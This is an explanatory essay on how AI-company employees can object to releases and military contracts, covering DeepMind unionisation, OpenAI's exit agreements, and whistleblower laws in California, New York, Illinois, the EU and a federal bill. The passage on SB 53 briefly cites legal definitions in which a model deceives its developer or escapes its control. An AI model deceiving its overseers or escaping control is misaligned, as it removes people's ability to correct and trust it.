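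Signing a letter seems much safer than disrupting the workplace. Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026), which relays BBC reporting, describes staff resigning from Google DeepMind over military work. By contrast, Google dismissed dozens of employees in April 2024 after sit-ins against a contract with the Israeli government. Microsoft dismissed four in August 2025 after protests on its premises over its work for the Israeli military. A month later, after a newspaper investigated how an Israeli military unit used Microsoft's services, the company cut off some of them. The protesters may have helped to keep attention on the issue, but they did not get their jobs back.

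Some DeepMind staff in Britain now want a permanent arrangement instead of another petition. In a May 2026 vote of existing union members, not all staff, 98% of those voting backed a bid for union recognition (Fortune, 2026). Google declined to recognise the unions voluntarily and offered talks through a mediation body (Alliance News, *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks*, 2026). In November, the unions asked a government committee to confirm that they had enough support to trigger a ballot. About 1,000 employees would be eligible for membership (Bot Mutiny, *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot*, 2026).

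Organisers want the right to refuse particular projects on ethical grounds. Engineers who objected would then have something closer to the authority to stop their own work, rather than having to take an individual risk as the hospital engineer did. But Steinhorn reports that DeepMind considers bargaining limited to matters such as hours and holiday pay. If the company is correct, staff could win the ballot and still have no right to refuse a project.

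### Should staff have this power?

There is a serious case against engineers using petitions to block military work. Voters choose the government, which answers to a legislature and the courts. If a thousand unelected Google engineers can keep a technology from the armed forces, they have a say over defence policy that other citizens lack, and they could use it against a policy that most people support. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has argued that Google needs to work with governments so that democratic values prevail. Companies can add that their managers, unlike petitioners, answer to owners and regulators for the whole business.

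The usual reply is that refusing to build something leaves others free to build it. After Google gave up Maven, the Pentagon could still hire other companies. A government may have the right to buy a weapon without having a right to a particular engineer's work. Turner also thinks Hassabis presents a false choice, because a company can serve a democratic government and still exclude certain uses by contract. Allowing "any lawful purpose" also doesn't show that voters have approved each purpose. Legal experts told Nolan that US agencies can already buy personal data from brokers and analyse it with AI, which amounts in practice to mass surveillance.

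This reply works well for an engineer who asks to be moved to another project. It is less convincing for a campaign that hopes to stop the project, especially one that relies on a few irreplaceable people. If they succeed, they have used something close to a veto, and it is fair to ask who they answer to.

Turner's own proposal would have given staff less power than that. He drafted rules for a seven-member review body, with two seats for the cloud business that sells the contracts. The body could delay a contract by at most 10 days and could only advise the chief executive, but a yearly report to all AI staff would disclose any time he overrode its advice. Hassabis asked two senior policy staff to evaluate the proposal, but Turner says he never received their assessment.

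The objection from democracy is also much weaker when the dispute is about whether a product works safely. None of these campaigns concerned a model that had failed a test. The hospital engineer thought an update would hurt patients, and he was probably better placed to know than the people who wanted to ship it. He was not trying to overrule voters or set policy. A tester who refuses to approve a model she thinks is dangerous is in a similar position. She may be wrong, but a short delay while someone independent checks her evidence takes no decision away from an elected government.

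## Whistleblowing: channels, retaliation and legal protection

An engineer who objects to a release and is overruled can still take her concern to someone other than her manager. Whistleblowing is less drastic than resigning and doesn't require organising a petition. How much it achieves depends on whether the recipient can act on the report and on how reporting affects her career.

### Where a report can go

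The tester at the imaginary company would normally tell her manager first, since he could speak to the vice-president the same afternoon. If his bonus depends on the launch, he may not pass her concern on. Her next option is an internal reporting channel, such as a hotline or web form, which usually goes to the legal or compliance department. Serious reports should reach the board, which can overrule the chief executive but may not meet for weeks.

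Outside the company, a developer can go to a regulator, which may be able to demand documents or impose a fine, or to a journalist, who can do neither but can publish within days. Both are harder for a product team to pressure than people inside the company, but they know less about the model and need longer to check a claim. Most whistleblower laws protect reporting to a manager or an authority, but few protect talking to a journalist.

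Anonymity protects whistleblowers less than one might expect. If only three testers had read a model's conversations about medicine, their managers would have a one-in-three chance of guessing which one reported a problem, and a better chance if she had already complained in a meeting. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis of the California law by the legal research group LawAI, predicts that companies will be able to identify many of the people who make anonymous internal reports. The law doesn't explicitly forbid companies from trying to identify them.

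### What happens to people who report

Much of the best evidence on whistleblowing comes from financial fraud. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) covers 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of them, auditors 10% and the Securities and Exchange Commission 7%. In 82% of the cases with a named employee, that person claimed that the company had responded by dismissing them, pressuring them to resign or changing their responsibilities.

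Financial rewards seemed to make employees more likely to expose fraud. In healthcare, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. The government pays for much of US healthcare, and people who report fraud against it can receive a share of the money it recovers. None of the AI laws discussed below offers a reward.

Internal reports are much more common than public scandals, and they can be a good sign. Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, analysed more than a million reports from employees of US public companies. A one standard deviation increase in a company's use of its reporting system was associated with 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and 20.4% lower settlements over three years. The data came from NAVEX, which sells reporting systems, and companies that encourage reports may also be better run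 in other ways. Still, the result fits the pattern at Toyota, where workers often pull a cord to flag problems and this isn't seen as a sign of a bad factory.

In surveys by the Ethics & Compliance Initiative, a membership body for corporate ethics staff, 79% of US employees who reported misconduct in 2020 said they had experienced retaliation, up from 44% in 2017. An increase that large in three years suggests that changes in the survey contributed, though employers may also have become harsher.

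In a poll that the software auditing company Engprax commissioned and published in 2023, 53% of software engineers said they had come across suspected wrongdoing at work. Of those who had reported it, 75% said they had faced retaliation the last time they did so. Junade Ali, the software engineer who runs Engprax, found in a second survey, of 600 engineers in Britain and the United States, that projects were 87% more likely to succeed if engineers felt free to discuss and address problems. Ali had a commercial interest in both surveys. Engprax's audits look more useful if engineers are afraid to speak up, and the second survey helped promote his book on managing software projects.

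The figures of 82%, 79% and 75% are similar but measure different things. The first covers people whose names became public in large fraud cases, many of whom had a legal claim to pursue. The other two come from surveys in which respondents decided for themselves what counted as retaliation, which could be anything from being dismissed to being snubbed. None of the figures can be used to estimate how likely a tester at an AI company is to lose her job for reporting a problem. They do show that many people who report wrongdoing believe they suffered for it, and their colleagues will draw conclusions from that.

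### OpenAI's exit agreements and the "right to warn"

In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or mention the agreement itself. Anyone who refused risked losing vested equity. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left over safety concerns, refused to sign although he expected this to cost him about $1.7 million, most of his family's wealth.

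Sam Altman said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. Later that month, the company removed the provision and released most former employees from their promise not to criticise it. But a threat like this can deter employees from speaking up even if the company never carries it out. If an employee has $1.7 million at stake and thinks there is a 10% chance of losing it, speaking up has an expected cost of $170,000.

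In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies for four commitments:

- not to make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks
- to set up an anonymous way of raising concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation
- to support a culture in which staff can criticise the company openly
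- not to retaliate against people who go public after other routes have failed

The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough, because those laws focus on illegal activity and many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

Companies have partly met these requests. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy*, published in October 2024, gives staff several ways to raise concerns, including an anonymous hotline. It also bans retaliation and confirms their right to report to government agencies. Anthropic promised in the 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that staff could report breaches of the policy anonymously, and that no agreement would stop them from raising safety concerns in public. That promise goes further than most laws. Google DeepMind was slower to change, and Sofia Liguori's contract still contained its lifelong ban on criticism in October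 2026.

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports people inside AI companies, is campaigning for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. Published policies would let employees compare their company's rules with those elsewhere before they need them, and let outsiders see who reads the reports. LawAI points out that if the company's own lawyers run the reporting channel, their duty is to the company and not to the person who reports.

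### Who has legal protection in December 2026

| Law | Whom it protects | What they may report | What counts as retaliation, and the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Employees who deal with the risk of critical safety incidents, but not contractors | A danger resulting from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law | The section gives no list. Damages, legal fees and court orders |
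| New York's general Labor Law | Employees and independent contractors | A breach of law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Dismissal, threats, penalties and harm to later job prospects. Reinstatement, lost pay and sometimes punitive damages |
| Illinois's AI law, from January 2027, and its general Whistleblower Act | Special rights for the same group as in California, and general protection for all employees | A breach of law, or a substantial and specific danger | Any "retaliatory action". Reinstatement and back pay under the general Act |
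| EU Whistleblowing Directive, covering the AI Act since August 2026 | Employees, contractors, suppliers, job applicants, former staff and others | A breach of EU law | Any unjustified harm, such as dismissal, a withheld promotion or a pay cut. Reinstatement and full back pay |
| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act, still a bill | Current and former employees and independent contractors | A breach of federal law, or a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger | Dismissal, demotion, threats, blacklisting or harassment. Reinstatement, double back pay and damages |

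### California

SB 53 gives its main protection to "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of a "critical safety incident". Such incidents include a developer losing control of a model and someone being injured as a result, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. LawAI thinks most people whose work relates to safety probably qualify, but a court could read the definition more narrowly. Legislators removed contractors from the bill, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. Since AI companies often hire contractors for red teaming, the law leaves out some of the people most likely to find a dangerous flaw.

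The danger must result from a *catastrophic risk*. This is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime, such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight
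- escape the control of its developer or user

This would exclude the risk of criminals using a model to attack hospitals' computers, however many patients the attack endangered, because a human would be directing it.

SB 53 is more useful when a company breaks its own rules. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have to publish a safety framework and follow it. If the framework says a failed test blocks a release, and the company releases the model anyway, it may be breaking the law. Any employee can report that, whether or not she works on safety. This gives the failed test some legal force, but it also gives companies a reason to put fewer firm rules in their frameworks.

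An employee who suffers retaliation has a fairly good position in court. According to the text published by FindLaw, she has to show only that her report was probably a contributing factor in the retaliation. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have treated her the same way for legitimate reasons. Before the case ends, a judge can issue a temporary order, such as one keeping her in her job, and must consider whether her treatment would deter her colleagues from speaking up.

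The state's own penalty for retaliation is weak, a fine of up to $10,000, which is 0.0001% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion. SB 53 also lets a covered employee use the anonymous internal channel if she reports in good faith, but protects her from retaliation only if she had reasonable cause for her belief. An employee who reports in good faith but without reasonable cause may therefore have no claim under SB 53 if her managers identify her and retaliate.

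### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act, a law on advanced AI that takes effect on 1 January 2027, adds no whistleblower protections. Whistleblower Network News' *New York’s Proposed RAISE Act Includes Employee Protections for AI Whistleblowers* (2025) reported that an earlier version of the bill banned retaliation. The final text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has no such section, but it preserves people's rights under other laws.

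New York's protections are better than California's in several ways. Section 740 of the state's Labor Law, reproduced in part in a notice from Ithaca College, protects employees who report a practice they reasonably believe to be a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The practice doesn't have to be illegal or threaten 50 people. The law also protects an employee who "objects to, or refuses to participate in" the practice. Legislators extended this protection to independent contractors in 2021, according to the Central New York Business Journal. Threatening to contact the immigration authorities counts as retaliation, which matters to engineers whose visas depend on their jobs.

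Illinois followed with a law that Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. It also takes effect on 1 January 2027. The law requires an anonymous internal channel, monthly updates to the person who reported, and quarterly summaries for directors. California's SB 53 already requires all three in almost the same words, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) praises the Illinois law for going beyond California's by including them.

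Illinois's advantage is its general Whistleblower Act, which the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* amended again. Since 2025, the general Act has protected any employee who in good faith tells a government agency, a supervisor or a board member about a substantial and specific danger. The AI law keeps California's narrow definition of catastrophe, but an employee whose concern falls outside it can rely on the general Act.

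The AI law also appears to contain a drafting error. It exempts employee reports under Section 30 from public records requests, but its whistleblower rules are in Section 20. A court might well correct this, but a nervous employee may not want to rely on that.

An engineer's protection therefore depends heavily on the state they work in. OpenAI and Anthropic are both headquartered in San Francisco, so many of their staff work in California, which offers the weakest protection of the three states against retaliation for reporting a danger that breaks no law.

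### The federal bill

A federal law could remove some of these differences. Senators introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) on 15 May 2025 and referred it to a committee. It has supporters in both parties, but it was still a bill in July 2026, when Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues analysed it in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2026). Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), which is selective, did not list it among enacted laws in August, and there is no sign that Congress has passed it since.

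The bill would protect contractors and allow reports to members of Congress, and employees could not sign these rights away. Its weakest point is probably the phrase about failing to respond "appropriately" to a danger. As Gitau and colleagues explain, a whistleblower might have to prove both that the danger existed and that the company's response was inadequate. A company could add a minor filter, call that its response and argue that the whistleblower had no protection.

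The bill wouldn't protect outside evaluators either. A researcher at a testing organisation usually has no contract with the AI company whose model she tests, so the bill wouldn't treat her as one of the company's workers.

The bill also doesn't mention shares. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures that put median pay for Anthropic's engineers at about $557,000 a year, roughly half of it in equity. Suppose an engineer earns $280,000 in salary and $280,000 in shares each year. Her company dismisses her for reporting a danger, she is out of work for a year, and she loses three years of unvested shares. Her loss is $280,000 in salary and $840,000 in shares, or $1.12 million in total. Double back pay on the salary alone would give her $560,000, half of her loss. If back pay included shares, she would receive $1.12 million, which would cover the full loss. Courts could award her other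 damages for the shares, but the law on this is unsettled, and she would have to decide whether to report without knowing if they would.

Gitau and colleagues want Congress to fix these gaps. All four did this work for AIWI or its partner organisation and openly campaign for the bill, but their reading of its wording is persuasive.

### The European Union

The European Union's Whistleblowing Directive, *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), protects a wider range of people than any of the American laws. According to a guide by Koivula and Koch, they include volunteers, shareholders and subcontractors, as well as colleagues and relatives who might suffer because of someone else's report. The employer has to show that any harm to the whistleblower had nothing to do with the report.

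The Directive covers a narrower range of reports in one respect, because they must concern a suspected breach of EU law. The suspicion can turn out to be mistaken, as long as there were reasonable grounds for it. Breaches of the AI Act have counted since 2 August 2026. The Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce *systemic risks*, meaning large-scale harms to the public, so an engineer who thinks such a model is unsafe may be able to argue that her company has broken the law. It is less clear whether the Directive covers risks from a model that a company uses only internally.

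The Directive also protects people who go public if an earlier report brought no adequate response in time, or if they reasonably believe there is imminent danger to the public. Neither California's SB 53 nor the federal bill has an equivalent. But each member state has written the Directive into its own law, with varying restrictions, and some may be slow to add the AI Act to theirs.

People with a professional connection to an AI provider can report anonymously to the EU's AI Office through the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. The Commission's two other complaint routes require a name, according to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*. An engineer in San Francisco could presumably use the tool, but the EU Whistleblower Directive wouldn't protect her job if she works under an American contract.

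### An unsafe product that breaks no law

The tester's chatbot is a good test of these laws. She believes it will encourage people to stop taking medicine they need. Her company has broken no rule that she knows of, and the vice-president has decided to launch. Suppose she reports her concern to a government agency, and the company dismisses her a week later.

In California, she would probably lose a claim under SB 53. The chatbot might harm more than 50 people, but it would do so over many conversations, not in the single incident the law requires, and bad medical advice isn't one of the three kinds of catastrophe the law covers. Her company may also be too small, since SB 53 applies only to developers that have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model. In January 2026, LawAI counted only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known examples, though the list is probably longer now.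 California's general whistleblower law protects reports of a breach of law, but she can't identify a law that was broken.

In New York, she has a much better case, because she reasonably believes the product is a danger to public health. The danger also has to be "substantial and specific". A general feeling that the model is too agreeable might not qualify, but a file of conversations in which it praises people for stopping insulin probably would. She could also have claimed protection for refusing to work on the release. In Illinois, a good-faith belief in such a danger would be enough to protect her if she reported it to an agency or a supervisor.

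In the EU, she would need to find a legal rule that the chatbot might break. A chatbot from a small company may not create systemic risk under the AI Act, but she might be able to rely on consumer protection or product safety law, which the Directive also covers. She would be wise to ask a lawyer before reporting. The federal bill might help her if it became law, but the company would argue that it had responded appropriately by reviewing her evidence and launching with a warning label.

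The signatories of the 2024 letter were therefore right about California but not about every state. New York's general law already protected reports of dangers that break no law when they wrote, and Illinois's has done so since 2025. The AI laws, which were written for catastrophes, do not protect the tester.

### The launch goes ahead

Even a tester with excellent legal protection can't use any of these laws to hold a release while someone investigates. The laws protect her job, but the product still goes out on schedule unless the company or an authority decides otherwise.

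Suppose the company begins a ten-day testing window on a Monday and releases the chatbot on the tenth day. The tester finds the problem on day 4, a Thursday, and reports it immediately. The table gives the latest day each response could arrive, counting a month as 30 days. The AI Office's response times come from eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*.

| Response | Time allowed | Latest day | Days after release |
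|---|---|---|---|
| Company acknowledges an internal report (EU) | 7 days | 11 | 1 |
| AI Office confirms that it has received a report | 7 working days | 15 | 5 |
| AI Office tells her whether it can handle the case | 14 working days | 24 | 14 |
| Large developer gives its first update (California and Illinois) | A month | 34 | 24 |
| Large developer's directors receive the report (California and Illinois) | A quarter | 94 | 84 |
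| AI Office explains what it has done | Three months, or six in exceptional cases | 94 or 184 | 84 or 174 |
| Company explains what it has done (EU) | Three months after the first 7 days | 101 | 91 |

Every deadline falls after the release, including the one for acknowledging receipt of the report. A company that takes a report seriously can answer the same day, but a company that wants to release before responding can do so without missing a deadline.

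Deadlines for reporting incidents usually begin too late to affect a release, because most kinds of critical safety incident involve harm that has already happened. In California, developers must report a critical safety incident to the authorities within 15 days. From January 2027, they must do so within 72 hours in New York and Illinois. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours.

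A quick response also helps only if whoever receives the report has the power to act. LawAI notes that California's attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when nobody has broken the law, and that the state's emergency office can't clearly make a company change its behaviour. The EU's AI Office has stronger powers. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand access to models, require companies to reduce risks and impose fines, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Governments can also act quickly when they choose to. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, though there is no public sign that a whistleblower prompted that decision.

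Companies could solve much of the timing problem themselves. They could send a report about an upcoming release to the board's safety committee within a day and hold the launch until the committee answers. OpenAI's committee can already halt a release, so it would mainly need to hear about the objection in time. Companies would have to limit this process to reports of serious harm and give the committee a short deadline, or anyone with a grudge could delay a product indefinitely.

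### Why a report can matter before anyone makes it

Defenders of whistleblower laws can reply that judging the laws by response times leaves out much of their benefit. A vice-president who knows that a tester could safely report her may decide against a harmful release, and the law would then have prevented it without anyone filing a report.

Suppose the vice-president thinks there is a 25% chance that the tester is right. A harmful release would cost the company only 40, because its users would bear most of the harm, and a delay would cost it 16. The expected loss from releasing is 0.25 × 40, or 10, so she releases. Now suppose she also sees a 20% chance that someone will report her decision to release, and that a report would cost the company 50 in fines, legal fees and bad publicity. This raises the expected loss from releasing to 20, so she delays the launch. With these invented numbers,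 any chance of a report above 12% would change her mind.

There is some evidence that whistleblowing reports change companies' behaviour. *The Deterrent Effect of Employee Whistleblowing on Firms' Financial Misreporting and Tax Aggressiveness* (Wilde, 2017) compared US companies whose employees had made whistleblowing allegations with similar companies. Those facing allegations became less likely to misreport their finances afterwards. The study does not show whether companies behave better because they fear a first allegation. Accounting also has detailed rules and a regulator that knows how to enforce them, so the effect on AI releases could be much smaller.

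Whistleblowing deters harmful releases only if a report can have serious consequences for the developer. Under the AI Act, the maximum fine for a provider of general-purpose models is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, that is €300 million, enough to make a chief executive reconsider a launch date. New York and Illinois cap the fine for a first violation at $1 million, a negligible sum for a company of that size. If a dangerous product is lawful, there may be no fine, and the main deterrent is bad publicity. However, the American laws give little or no protection to employees who speak to the press.

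Managers who fear whistleblowing may also show test results to fewer people or ask testers to raise problems by phone instead of in writing. The company would then be less likely to face a report, but also less likely to understand its own product. Laws that protect internal reports as firmly as external ones reduce this risk somewhat, because an employee who can safely tell her manager has less need to tell anyone else.
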